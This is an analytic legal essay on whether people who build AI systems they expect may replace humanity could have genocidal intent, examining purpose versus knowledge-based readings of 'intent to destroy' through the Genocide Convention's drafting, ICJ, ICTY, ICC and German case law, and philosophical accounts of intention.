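# Genocidal intent and projects that foresee human disappearance without seeking it

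## The legal definition of genocide and the grades of intention

Genocide is the crime under international law of attacking a national, ethnical, racial or religious group with the intent to destroy that group. This intent separates genocide from other mass crimes. An army that lacks it can kill tens of thousands of civilians without committing genocide, and a lone killer who has it can in theory commit genocide with very few victims. Builders are people who direct or carry out the development of AI systems that may replace humanity. Some of them accept replacement, a future in which AI systems continue and humans no longer exist, as a possible result of their work. The question is whether someone who expects humans to disappear because of their project, but does not seek this, can have the intent that genocide requires. Much of the answer depends on the word "intent", which lawyers use for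 several states of mind that people ordinarily distinguish.

The definition comes from the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948), which lawyers call the Genocide Convention. The opening clause of its Article II requires an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part", and the object of that intent must be "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such". These four kinds are the protected groups. The perpetrator must also commit at least one of five acts:

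- (a) killing members of the group;
- (b) causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- (c) deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, in whole or in part;
- (d) imposing measures meant to stop its members from having children;
- (e) taking the group's children away by force and giving them to another group.

Only the first of these acts is killing. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, points out that the definition requires neither the scale of the Holocaust nor, in principle, any killing.

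Humanity as a whole is not one of the four kinds of group, and a gradual displacement without violence may not amount to any of the five acts. Both points would need argument in a real case. The discussion below assumes that the builder's project affects a protected group and that someone commits one of the five acts against it, which leaves only the mental element to examine.

### Intent for the act and intent for the group

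Genocide requires two kinds of intent. General intent concerns the individual act. Someone who kills members of a group must intend to kill them and know that they belong to the group. Special intent, or *dolus specialis*, concerns the group itself. Just Security's *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited* describes it as an intent that the act should contribute to the group's destruction. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that decides disputes between states, made the same distinction in 2007 in Bosnia's case against Serbia. It held that deliberate killings were not enough because Article II "requires a further mental element" (quoted in a 2025 legal brief by the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq). The ICJ also separates the two questions in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), its ruling on Myanmar's campaign against the Rohingya, where the judges examine the acts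 first and genocidal intent afterwards.

In *What does 'intent to destroy' in genocide mean?*, the German criminal lawyer Ambos (2009) calls the upper layer an ulterior intent because it extends beyond what has to happen for the crime to be committed. According to Just Security's *Elements of Genocide*, the group's destruction "may or may not occur". Similarly, someone who breaks into a house to steal can be a burglar even if the safe is empty. Ambos gives the example of a white racist who, acting alone, will only manage to kill a few people but commits genocide if he intends to destroy the black population of a large city.

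A group can also perish through the acts of a person who never had the intent to destroy it. So the size of the result, even human extinction, cannot by itself establish special intent, although a court might treat it as evidence.

General intent is much the easier layer to satisfy. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that codifies international law, wrote in 1996 that the five acts do not normally happen by accident or mere negligence. It said that perpetrators usually know that certain consequences are likely, but that such awareness about the immediate victims is not enough for genocide. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "killing" in the genocide definition requires the same mental state as murder as a crime against humanity. A killer who foresees a probable death and accepts it therefore meets the requirement of general intent.

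The ICJ has been less clear about this. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the majority wrote that civilian deaths fall outside "killing" if the attackers aimed exclusively at military targets and did not cause the deaths deliberately. Judge Joan Donoghue disagreed, writing that deaths from such attacks can be intentional killings and that the lawfulness of the attack could bear on the evidence of genocidal intent. Just Security reads the majority narrowly, as referring to shelling that fully complied with the laws of war. That seems the better reading, because neither side had asked the judges to rule on reckless attacks. Under this reading, many people could meet the lower requirement without intending to destroy any group.

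### From purpose down to negligence

Criminal lawyers grade states of mind by how certain a person is of a result and what attitude they take to it. In a stock example, a man insures cargo for far more than it is worth, ships it on a passenger plane and hides a bomb in the crate so that he can collect the insurance money. In many versions he insures the plane instead. Expert Witness, a British directory of experts for the courts, traces the example to a 1975 murder appeal and a 1987 article by the jurist Glanville Williams. Whether the man intends the passengers' deaths depends on details that are easy to vary.

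| Grade | State of mind | Civil-law name | Common-law name | The bomber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acts in order to bring the result about, for its own sake or as a means | *Dolus directus* in the first degree | Direct intent | He has also insured a passenger's life, and needs that passenger dead |
| Oblique intention | Is practically certain that the result will follow, without aiming at it | *Dolus directus* in the second degree | Oblique or indirect intent; "knowledge" in the US Model Penal Code | He sets the timer for mid-flight |
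| *Dolus eventualis* | Sees the result as a real possibility and accepts it | *Dolus eventualis* | Close to recklessness | He sets the timer for an hour after landing, knowing that the flight often runs late |
| Negligence | Does not see the risk, but should have | *Culpa* | Negligence | He misreads the timetable and thinks the plane will be standing empty in a hangar |

A man who times a bomb to explode mid-flight so that he can collect the insurance certainly intends the explosion, because he cannot collect without it, but the deaths do nothing for him. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies two formal counterfactual accounts of intention to this case and finds that the man does not directly intend the deaths under either. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* similarly concludes that a terrorist who wants only to damage property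 may be as sure of causing death as any murderer is and still not intend it. Lawyers have mostly been unwilling to let a murder charge fail for this reason, so they use the concept of oblique intention. The usual argument for it is the moral one that a man who accepts that everyone on board will die seems about as blameworthy as one who wanted them dead.

English judges took nearly forty years to settle how certain of death or serious injury a defendant must have been to be guilty of murder. In 1961 they thought it enough that the accused foresaw either as "likely". In 1975 three judges upheld the conviction of a woman who had burnt down a rival's house and killed the rival's children, but each gave a different test: high probability, probability, and a serious risk. In 1998 the House of Lords confirmed a stricter standard, virtual certainty, in *Regina v. Woollin*. A father had lost his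 temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, but Lord Steyn found that this phrase "blurred the line between intention and recklessness". The Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

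Lord Steyn accepted the awkward consequence that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may escape a murder conviction, because he did not foresee that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn also cautioned that "intent" need not mean precisely the same thing everywhere in the criminal law. So even where the law of murder counts foresight of a virtual certainty as intention, the same foresight is not necessarily an "intent to destroy" a group in the law of genocide.

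There is a further complication about what the certainty attaches to. Suppose the bomb is badly made and has one chance in ten of going off. If it does go off, in mid-flight, everyone dies:

- P(explosion | bomb planted) = 0.1
- P(deaths | explosion) = 1

Suppose instead that the bomb is reliable and the man sets it for an hour after landing, but one flight in ten is late enough to still be in the air when it explodes. Then P(explosion | bomb planted) = 1 and P(deaths | explosion) = 0.1. The passengers' overall risk is one in ten in both cases. Under the definition in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), only the man with the unreliable bomb has oblique intention, because the deaths are almost certain if his plan works. The man with the reliable bomb is taking a risk, because he can collect his money with nobody hurt. The man with the unreliable bomb would still have oblique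 intention if it turned out to be a dud, since what he intended does not depend on what happened.

Read literally, the *Woollin* wording gives the opposite result for the bad bomb, because a man who knows that his device will probably fail does not foresee death as a virtual certainty. This difference between the two formulas matters for any project that may well fail but would have a known side-effect if it succeeded, and some builders may be working on such a project.

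Probability separates oblique intention from *dolus eventualis*, while the line between *dolus eventualis* and the grades below it depends more on attitude. In the *Stakić* case, the Yugoslav tribunal said that *dolus eventualis* exists when someone does something life-endangering and "reconciles himself" to the likelihood of death. It added that even conduct of minimal risk can qualify if the person shows manifest indifference to human life. Common-law recklessness is close, but it centres on the conscious disregard of a risk. If a bomber knows that flights can be late but sincerely trusts that this one will be on time, an English lawyer may consider him reckless, while a German lawyer would consider him negligent because he has not accepted the deaths.

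Suppose now that the passengers are the last members of a small religious community, and that the man knows this when he sets the timer for mid-flight. He has general intent, since he is certain that he will kill them. He is equally certain that the community will cease to exist, though he may regret it. On the purpose-based reading, "intent to destroy" means aiming at the group's destruction, so he is a mass murderer but has not committed genocide. On the knowledge-based reading, it is enough for at least some perpetrators to know that the group will be destroyed, so he may have committed genocide. International judges have mostly taken the purpose-based reading.

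### Courts for states and courts for persons

Several bodies apply the definition, in different roles. The ICJ hears disputes between states under Article IX of the Genocide Convention, including disputes over whether a state is responsible for genocide, but it does not convict anyone. In November 2026 it held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), all of the court's orders were directed at the state, which must, for example, investigate suspects and change its law.

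Article VI of the Genocide Convention provides for individuals to be tried in the state where the act took place, or before an international tribunal whose jurisdiction the states concerned have accepted. The UN Security Council set up two such tribunals in the 1990s, for the former Yugoslavia and for Rwanda, and much of the detailed case law on genocidal intent comes from them. The Statute of the permanent International Criminal Court (ICC) repeats the definition in Article II of the Convention. Article IV of the Convention covers private individuals as well as rulers and public officials. A company founder or an engineer can therefore legally be guilty of genocide, and would be tried before a national court or the ICC.

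ICJ rulings still bear on such a trial because the ICJ also has to apply the definition of the crime. *‘Where is my mind?’* draws from the Bosnian and Croatian judgments the point that the court can hold a state responsible only if someone has committed genocide as the Convention defines it. The ICJ's judges have largely followed the Yugoslav tribunal on what that definition means. Deen-Racsmány (2026), in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”*, notes that both The Gambia and Myanmar accepted the dominant interpretation at the hearings in January 2026. The ICJ's best-known contribution is a rule of proof, under which conduct establishes genocidal intent only if no reasonable explanation of the conduct excludes that intent. Martin complains that public debate confuses this rule with the standard of proof and with the choice between purpose and knowledge. If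 a builder had said openly what they expected to happen, a court would have less to infer, and the choice between purpose and knowledge would matter more.

Criminal courts define "intent" differently. Article 30 of the ICC Statute says that, unless another provision applies, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This covers purpose and oblique intention but not *dolus eventualis*, so an ICC prosecutor has to prove more about the killings themselves than a prosecutor at the Yugoslav tribunal did. In England, as Ambos notes, the International Criminal Court Act 2001 defines intention, for genocide specifically, to include awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. Read literally, this would let an English jury convict a defendant who knew that a group would perish but did not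 want it to. The international tribunals have refused to convict on that basis.

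## Why the tribunals require an aim to destroy

The Genocide Convention does not define "intent", so international judges had no equivalent of the English Act to follow. They derived the purpose-based reading from the drafting history, a 1996 commentary and a handful of trials about Rwanda and Bosnia. That reading is fairly settled, although some of the judgments behind it contain less argument than their later influence would suggest.

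### From "purpose" to "intent"

The UN Secretariat's *Draft Convention on the Crime of Genocide*, completed in June 1947, was the earliest official text and the plainest. It described genocide as an act directed against a group "with the purpose of destroying" it. In its commentary, the Secretariat distinguished genocide from unintended losses. Civilians often die in large numbers in wartime, and the Secretariat left these deaths to the laws of war unless a belligerent was trying to exterminate a population.

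Later drafts dropped the word "purpose". Fabijanić Gagro reports in *Mental and Material Elements of Genocide* that a preliminary version referred only to "deliberate acts directed against" a group, and that the United States then proposed adding "intent". In hindsight, the change matters because many legal systems count oblique intention as intent, even though it is not purpose.

The General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, settled the final wording in late 1948. In October the Soviet delegate, Morozov, argued that there was no need to discuss premeditation because genocide "could be committed only with a definite aim" (United Nations, 1948). He therefore wanted to replace the word "deliberate" with "criminal". At a later meeting, the Philippine delegate objected that the convention already called genocide a crime (United Nations, 1948). The final text contains neither word.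 Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later said the drafters had left out premeditation because the special intent made it superfluous and because it would have made the crime even harder to prove.

The delegates also had to decide whether to define the crime by its aim or by its result. A definition by result would have spared prosecutors from having to prove a state of mind, and some delegates feared that the word "intent" would give defendants an easy excuse. One set of Soviet amendments, preserved in a United Nations document, went part of the way. It would have replaced the first four acts on the draft list with two:

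- the physical destruction of a group, in whole or in part;
- the deliberate creation of living conditions "aimed at the physical destruction" of a group, in whole or in part.

If genocide were defined as the destruction of a group, a killer would have to destroy at least part of the group before the crime was complete. The committee instead listed acts against individual members, such as killing them, and required that the perpetrator intend to destroy the group in whole or in part. A finding of genocide therefore depends heavily on the mental element.

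The drafting history therefore favours requiring an aim. The first draft used the word "purpose", and even the delegation that proposed a result-based wording believed genocide always had a definite aim. But none of these exchanges deals with a person who is certain that a group will perish and does not want it to. Ambos agrees with the American scholar Alexander Greenawalt that the history is inconclusive on this point. That seems right, because a delegate who spoke of "intent" in 1948 was probably thinking of the Nazi leadership, for whom the distinction between aim and certainty made no difference.

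### The 1996 commentary

Fifty years later, when the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda began work, there was still almost no case law. One of the few authoritative guides to the definition was a commentary by the International Law Commission (1996), written for a draft code of international crimes that copied the Convention's wording. The Commission considered it insufficient for perpetrators to be aware of what would probably happen to the immediate victims. It also required "a specific intent with respect to the overall consequences" of the act. It described the group as the ultimate target, and the killing of an individual as an incremental step towards destroying it.

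This requirement is narrower than it first appears, because it contrasts awareness of what will happen to the victims with intent about the group, and does not mention awareness of what will happen to the group. The surrounding language about objectives and targets supports the purpose-based reading more strongly. Elsewhere the Commission wrote that it is enough to act with "the clear intention of bringing about" the group's total or partial destruction.

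A passage about subordinates, however, gives some support to the opposite view. The Commission imagined a soldier ordered to go from house to house and kill only members of a particular group. He does not need to know every detail of the plan, but he cannot be unaware of its effect on the group, and he cannot escape liability by "ignoring the obvious". The Commission wrote that the definition requires "a degree of knowledge of the ultimate objective". *A theoretical re-examination of dolus specialis in international criminal law* (Broka-Kovalevska, 2025) takes this as support for the knowledge-based reading. But the Commission concluded that a court may infer the necessary "knowledge and intent" from the nature of the order. On the more natural reading, the soldier's knowledge is evidence of his intent rather than a substitute for it. The passage does not address how to treat a soldier who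 understands everything and hates what he is doing.

### Akayesu

In September 1998 the tribunal for Rwanda convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of a Rwandan commune, in the first genocide judgment by an international court. The judges wrote that special intent "demands that the perpetrator clearly seeks to produce the act charged". The verb "seeks" suggests an aim, but the definition directs that aim at the act charged rather than the destruction of the group. Anyone who deliberately kills a person seeks to produce that act, whatever they think of the victim's group. Ambos notes that later judgments of the same tribunal followed this definition but also required the aim of destroying the group.

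The Akayesu judges also wrote that an offender is culpable because he "knew or should have known" that his act would destroy a group in whole or in part. Taken literally, these words would allow a conviction for genocide by negligence. The judges cannot have meant this, because they had just said that the offender must act with a clear intent to destroy the group. They also said that the perpetrator commits the individual act to realise an ulterior motive, the group's destruction. The phrase "knew or should have known" is best treated as loose drafting. Later courts adopted the "clearly seeks" formula and did not build a negligence standard on this phrase.

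The judgment's treatment of accomplices also influenced the law. A year later, the Yugoslav tribunal read it to mean that a person who knew he was helping to destroy a group, but did not share that goal, was guilty of complicity in genocide rather than of genocide itself.

### Jelisić

Goran Jelisić was a 23-year-old farm mechanic when Serbian forces attacked the town of Brčko, in north-eastern Bosnia, in the spring of 1992. They separated out the Muslim and Croat men and held many of them at Luka camp, a group of warehouses in a former port. *The Prosecutor v. Goran Jelisic* (1999), the trial judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), describes how, for about two weeks in May, Jelisić took detainees out after interrogation and shot them, usually in the back of the head or neck. He called himself the "Serbian Adolf". Witnesses reported him saying that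 he wanted to rid the world of Muslims, that 70% of the detainees were to be killed, and that he had to execute twenty or thirty people before his morning coffee.

He pleaded guilty to 31 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity, including a dozen murders, but not to genocide. In October 1999 the trial judges acquitted him of genocide before his lawyers had begun their defence. They accepted that he had killed members of a protected group and had chosen his victims because they were Muslims, but they did not find that he had intended to destroy the group. They considered two ways he might have had that intent.

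One possibility was that Jelisić had taken part in a wider plan to destroy the Muslims of Brčko. The judges thought the evidence for such a plan was too weak. Witnesses had seen lists of people to be executed, but nobody could show how the lists were made or whether Jelisić relied on them. One witness said that he seemed to pick names from a list at random. The camp had also released eighty to a hundred of its six or seven hundred detainees on a single day.

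The judges also considered whether Jelisić had formed the intent alone. They accepted that this was possible in theory, since the Convention does not require a plan or an organisation, but they saw an immature man with a disturbed personality who enjoyed his power and killed arbitrarily. He had made one prominent Muslim play Russian roulette for a pass out of the camp, and had let another man go after beating him.

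The prosecution had also argued that Jelisić did not have to seek the group's destruction, and that it was enough if he knew his acts would inevitably, or even only probably, cause it. The trial judges answered by citing Akayesu, but then turned to whether genocide had taken place at all "before even ruling on the level of intention required". Their oral summary had been looser still. IWPR, a news organisation that followed the trials, reported that the presiding judge spoke of "desire or at least a clear knowledge" of participating in genocide. The trial therefore did not produce a clear ruling that knowledge was insufficient.

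The prosecution appealed, and the appeal judges took its position to be that a person has the necessary state of mind in any of three cases:

- he consciously desired his acts to destroy the group, in whole or in part;
- he knew that his acts were destroying the group, in whole or in part;
- he helped in an ongoing genocide, knowing that his acts formed part of it and would probably contribute to the group's destruction.

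In July 2001, the ICTY appeal judges in *Prosecutor v. Goran Jelisic* answered that special intent requires that the perpetrator "seeks to achieve the destruction, in whole or in part," of a protected group. This became the standard formula for the purpose-based reading. It excludes the second case on the prosecution's list, in which a perpetrator knows his acts are destroying the group but does not seek its destruction. The third case concerns helpers, for whom the tribunal later developed separate rules.

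The judges gave little argument for the formula. They said that the tribunal's Statute defines the required intent as the intent to accomplish certain types of destruction, and that the prosecution had misunderstood the trial judgment. In their view, the trial judges had used the phrase *dolus specialis* only as a name for this intent and had not imported a stricter concept from a national legal system. They did not discuss why the definition should exclude someone who is certain that their acts will destroy a group but does not aim to destroy it.

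Jelisić had repeatedly announced that he wanted the Muslims gone, so his case turned on whether he meant it. The appeal judges disagreed with the trial judges on this question and found that a reasonable court could have convicted him on the prosecution's evidence. A disturbed personality does not stop someone from forming an intent to destroy a group, and a court could have treated his few acts of mercy as aberrations. The appeal judges still refused to order a retrial, because Jelisić was already serving 40 years for the same killings, the error had not been his fault, and the tribunal had limited resources and an uncertain future. His acquittal on the genocide count therefore stands, although the evidence might have met even the stricter test, which requires an aim to destroy the group.

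Later cases made the rule firmer. In September 2001 the trial judges in *Sikirica* adopted the "seeks to achieve" formula and declined to examine theories of intent, calling the matter a "relatively simple issue of interpretation". The *Blagojević* trial judgment of 2005 rejected the prosecution's old argument, holding that it was "not sufficient that the perpetrator simply knew" that the crime would inevitably or likely destroy the group, because destruction had to be the aim. By then the tribunal had also applied the distinction to a general, Radislav Krstić, who knew of other people's genocidal intent without sharing it.

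Other bodies reached similar conclusions. In a 2008 ruling on killings connected with Srebrenica, Bosnia's national war crimes court said that genocidal intent can only result from "a deliberate and conscious aim". A UN commission of inquiry on Darfur required that the perpetrator consciously desire the destruction and know that his acts would bring it about. Much of this agreement is not independent, since the courts largely cite each other and their formula goes back to a few sentences in Akayesu and Jelisić. A new court would still need a strong reason to depart from that formula.

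### The ICC Statute

Any future trial at the ICC would start from that court's own Statute. Article 30 makes people liable only if they commit the "material elements" of a crime with intent and knowledge. Its definition of intent covers results that a person knows will follow in the ordinary course of events. If this definition also governed the "intent to destroy", knowing that the group's destruction would follow would be enough for genocide.

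The prevailing view is that Article 30 of the Rome Statute governs general intent and leaves special intent to the definition of genocide. There are two textual reasons for this. First, Article 30 begins with the words "unless otherwise provided", and the ICC's definition of genocide provides otherwise by requiring an additional intent to destroy a group. Second, Article 30 applies only to the material elements of a crime, meaning things that must actually happen or exist. The killing of a group member and the victim's membership of the group are material elements. The group's destruction is not, because the crime can be complete without it.

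This argument shows only that the default rule does not automatically apply, not that the special rule must be stricter. The definition of genocide uses the same word, "intent", without saying that it means purpose, and one could reasonably expect a word to have the same meaning throughout a statute. Ambos observes that the French and Spanish versions seem to support the purpose reading, while the English version is ambiguous. In practice, the earlier case law has been decisive. When ICC judges first considered genocide, in their 2009 decision on an arrest warrant for Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir, they noted the knowledge-based reading but followed the traditional one. They added that the choice would matter only for low- and mid-level perpetrators, whom the ICC does not normally pursue. This leaves open how the court would treat a senior person who knows that a group will perish but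 has some other aim.

Article 30 may add a requirement even for people who have the aim. Suppose a man wants to destroy a group but believes he has only a remote chance of contributing to its destruction. According to C.H. Beck's commentary on the Genocide Convention, courts have not had to decide how likely such a person must think success is. In its view, arguing that the aim is enough by itself would be too bold, because Article 30 treats knowledge as essential to the mental element unless the Statute provides otherwise. If that is right, an ICC prosecutor would have to prove both the aim and some realistic awareness that it might succeed.

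The ICC also uses the Elements of Crimes, which the member states adopted to help judges apply the definitions. For genocide, it adds the condition that the conduct must either form part of "a manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group or be conduct that "could itself effect such destruction". A soldier who kills one person during a campaign of extermination can satisfy the first alternative. The second covers someone who acts outside any campaign but has the means to destroy the group, for example by releasing a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

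This makes the ICC's definition narrower than the Yugoslav tribunal's, which requires no plan or policy. The lone racist in Ambos's example, who can kill only a few people, would have trouble meeting either alternative unless others were doing the same. The condition might be easy to satisfy for a very powerful technology, but the prosecution would still have to prove intent separately.

### The words "as such"

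The definition of genocide requires an intent to destroy the group "as such". The International Law Commission explained that the perpetrator must want to destroy the group as "a separate and distinct entity", and not merely some individuals because they belong to it. The Commission drew on a 1946 General Assembly resolution, which said that genocide denies entire groups the right to exist, as homicide denies individuals the right to live.

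The Jelisić trial judges found that Jelisić selected his victims because they were Muslims, which is enough for persecution, a crime against humanity. For genocide, each killing also had to be a step towards destroying the Muslim community, in whole or at least in substantial part. For example, a gang that murders members of a minority to frighten the others into paying protection money selects its victims by group, but it does not aim to destroy the group, because it wants the survivors' money.

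The words "as such" were a compromise. An earlier draft had listed the grounds on which the perpetrator must act, such as the victims' national origin or religious belief. Some delegates wanted to keep the list because they thought hatred of the group was what made genocide distinctive. Others feared that defendants would escape conviction by claiming a motive that was not on it, such as profit or military advantage. In October 1948 the Sixth Committee had to decide whether to list motives, and the United Nations (1948) record shows that France and Venezuela had proposed amendments in case it decided not to. Venezuela's amendment replaced the list with "as such". Delegates who cared about motive could read one into the phrase, while the others could point out that the text no longer named any.

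The compromise left "as such" with two possible meanings. It can describe what the perpetrator wants to destroy, the group itself, or why he wants to destroy it, because of its identity. Courts have relied mainly on the first meaning and do not treat a personal motive such as greed as a defence. Even the first meaning makes the knowledge-based reading a little harder to defend. A person whose project will kill everyone in a region may know that several religious communities will cease to exist, but it sounds strained to say that he intends to destroy each of them as a distinct entity if he has never thought about them. But "as such" does not specify how strongly a person must want the result, and it would also make sense in a statute that expressly accepted knowledge as sufficient.

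### Gravity, stigma and the neighbouring crimes

Judges have also given broader reasons for being strict, most commonly the gravity of the crime. In Krstić's appeal, the Yugoslav tribunal called genocide "one of the worst crimes known to humankind" and said that its gravity is "reflected in the stringent requirement" of special intent. This supports a demanding standard of some kind, but the reasoning may be circular. Fabijanić Gagro, like many lawyers, thinks the special intent is what makes genocide exceptionally grave. If so, the crime's gravity cannot also be an independent reason for defining that intent narrowly. A person who knowingly wipes out a people for some other purpose has arguably done something just as grave.

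Stigma is a related concern. The Rwanda tribunal repeatedly called genocide the "crime of crimes", and a convicted person carries that label for life, whatever the sentence. In Jelisić's case little besides the label was at stake, since a retrial would have concerned killings for which he already had a 40-year sentence. Judges who see the label as a distinct punishment have reason to reserve it for people who clearly deserve it. The public mostly understands genocide as an attempt to exterminate a people, so a conviction based on knowledge alone would lead people to believe, wrongly, that the defendant had that aim.

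The need to keep genocide separate from crimes against humanity is probably the best of these reasons. Persecution covers attacks on people because of their group, and the International Law Commission wrote that it applies where the special intent for genocide is missing. Extermination covers mass killing, including the killing of people with no characteristic in common. The ICTY has described genocide as an extreme and most inhumane form of persecution, so the two crimes can involve the same acts against the same victims, and the aim to destroy distinguishes them. If knowledge were enough, many large-scale exterminations of a protected group would automatically count as genocide, because people who organise killing on that scale usually understand what it will do to the group.

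A knowledge-based test would still distinguish genocide from persecution. A persecutor who drives people from their homes without expecting the group to perish would not be guilty of genocide under either that test or the purpose-based one. The purpose-based test is stricter, but mass killers who lack the aim it requires can still receive very long sentences for other crimes.

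## Destruction as an end, as a means and as a by-product

People who destroy a group usually want something else, such as its land or the favour of a government that hates it. The purpose-based reading covers them as well as the fanatics who want the destruction for its own sake, because acting for a purpose includes bringing something about as a means. A settler who kills every member of a people so that nobody is left to claim their valley intends to destroy them, even if he bears them no ill will and would have preferred to buy the valley.

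### Motive and intent

Criminal lawyers distinguish intent, which is what a person is trying to bring about, from motive, which is why they want it. A nephew who poisons his aunt to inherit her house intends to kill her, and his financial motive is no defence. In the Jelisić appeal, the ICTY judges applied this rule to genocide, writing that a perpetrator may act for economic benefit, political advantage or some form of power and still have the special intent. They also thought it irrelevant that Jelisić had enjoyed the killings. Ambos sees this as an implicit criticism of the trial judges, who had asked whether special intent "motivated" him.

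The rule only stops a defendant from using his motive as a defence. The prosecution must still show that he aimed at the destruction, even if only as a means to something else. Ambos illustrates this with the military occupation of a region where a protected group lives. Suppose the occupiers kill or deport members of the group to destroy it, because they think they cannot hold the region otherwise. They then intend the destruction as an intermediate goal. If the group instead perishes as an unwelcome side-effect of the fight for the region, the occupiers do not aim at its destruction, although their final goal is the same.

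In 2015 German judges had to apply this distinction to Onesphore Rwabukombe, who seems to have cared mostly about his job. Rwabukombe, a Hutu, was mayor of Muvumba, a commune of about 65,000 people in northern Rwanda. After a mainly Tutsi rebel army attacked from Uganda in 1990, the residents fled south, and by 1993 they were living in three refugee camps that he administered. On 11 April 1994 soldiers, police, militiamen and local people attacked the church grounds at Kiziguro, where at least 450 people, nearly all of them Tutsi, had taken shelter. The attackers killed about 400 of them, possibly more. Rwabukombe had attended the meeting that planned the attack, and he stood beside the man who ordered it to begin.

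A Frankfurt court sentenced Rwabukombe in 2014 to 14 years in prison for aiding genocide, but not for committing it. It found that he was not particularly concerned with destroying the Tutsi, and that he took an interest in the welfare of those in his own commune. He had also repeated the government's propaganda against the Tutsi in speeches, and was willing to act on it when this seemed useful for keeping his position. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2015), overturned the judgment because the Frankfurt judges should have considered whether destroying at least part of the group was, for him, a necessary means of keeping his post. The BGH wrote that it is enough if the destruction is the perpetrator's *Zwischenziel*, or intermediate goal, even if it is not his final goal or his motive. It treated this as a general rule of German criminal law and cited an earlier ruling on fraud.

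The BGH still required the perpetrator to want the group's destruction as a goal, so knowledge alone was not enough. It did not find that Rwabukombe had this intent, and it sent the case back for retrial. The OLG Frankfurt then convicted him as a co-perpetrator and sentenced him to life in prison in *Verurteilung wegen Mittäterschaft am Völkermord in Ruanda 1994* (2015). The BGH rejected his appeal the following July.

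One step in the BGH's suggestion is doubtful, because Rwabukombe's career depended on showing loyalty to the regime, which may not have required the Tutsi to perish. If the people at Kiziguro had escaped despite his visible efforts to stop them, he would probably have remained mayor. His conduct during the attack is better evidence of his intent. When he heard that the attackers would not finish before the rebels arrived, he drove to the camps and fetched more men. Later he told those surrounding the grounds to make sure that nobody escaped. He could have been performing for his superiors, but he acted as though he wanted no one to survive.

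### The test of failure

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), the legal philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes a means from a side-effect by asking whether the agent's action would have failed, at least in part, if the effect had not occurred. He applies this test to the arsonist in the 1975 English murder case, who wanted to frighten her rival out of town. Her plan would have failed if the house had not caught fire or the rival had not been frightened, so she intended both the fire and the fright. It would not have failed if everyone had got out unharmed, so she did not intend the deaths, although she foresaw that someone would probably die or be injured.

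The test depends on what the agent believes at the time. Duff imagines someone who sends a begging letter full of lies. The recipient sees through it but sends money anyway. The writer deceived no one, but he intended to, because he thought when he wrote the letter that it would work only if the recipient believed it. In the same way, someone who exterminates a people to get their land intends to destroy them even if, unknown to him, they were about to sell it.

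A side-effect can also be welcome without being intended. A teacher who gives an essay the failing grade it deserves may be glad that this will hurt the student. If she would have given the same grade anyway, and would not think she had failed if the student took it well, she did not act in order to hurt him. For genocide, this means hating a group is neither necessary nor sufficient for intending its destruction, although it may be good evidence of that intent.

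Suppose a government wants to dam a river to generate electricity, and the reservoir will flood the only territory of a people of eight hundred. The energy minister knows that some of them will refuse to leave and will drown. He also knows, from what happened to a neighbouring people, that those who leave will die within a few years. He is as certain as anyone can be that the group will perish, but the project does not depend on its destruction. If the whole people found another valley and flourished there, the dam would generate just as much electricity and the minister would be relieved. The destruction is a by-product, and on the purpose-based reading he lacks special intent.

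Suppose a mining company is paying for the same dam. The people hold a legal title to the mountains above the valley, and the title will lapse only if they die out. The company's director wants the reservoir because it will end the title. He has nothing against the people and ultimately wants copper, but if they survived, he would have spent the company's money for nothing. He therefore intends their destruction as a means, and his financial motive does not change that. He and the minister could build identical dams and kill the same people with the same knowledge.

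Many readers will feel that the minister is not much better than the director. Duff's theory can accommodate this, because he holds people responsible for an expected side-effect if it gave them a strong reason not to act and they acted anyway. Duff would describe the minister as intending to build the dam "despite" the destruction, and as destroying the people *intentionally* but not acting *with the intention* of destroying them. The American philosopher Michael Bratman draws a similar distinction in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), where he argues that people do not always intend what they do intentionally.

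The Genocide Convention covers acts committed "with intent to destroy" a group. In ordinary English, that phrase is closer to acting with an intention than to doing something intentionally, so the wording gives some support to the purpose-based reading. This support is not conclusive, because lawmakers do not always use "with intent" in its ordinary sense, and Duff treats what the phrase ought to mean in any particular statute as a separate question.

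### What intending involves

Bratman's account, set out in a 1987 book, starts from the role of intentions in planning. Someone who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about. The intention also rules out plans that would prevent the result, and the person adjusts what they do if the result starts to seem unlikely.

His best-known example concerns two bomber pilots. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces it to Elizabeth Anscombe's discussion of terror bombing in the Second World War and to similar cases by Jonathan Bennett. Terror Bomber attacks a school so that the children's deaths will demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. If both learn that a planned troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has to cancel the movement or find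 another target, while Strategic Bomber can let it go ahead and may be glad of it.

The mining director is in Terror Bomber's position. If surveyors tell him that the water will stop ten metres below the village, he needs a higher wall. If a charity offers to resettle the whole people safely at its own expense, he must find a way to refuse. The minister can accept the offer without changing his plan. Turning it down out of laziness, or because it would delay the opening ceremony, would be monstrous, but it would not make the destruction one of his aims.

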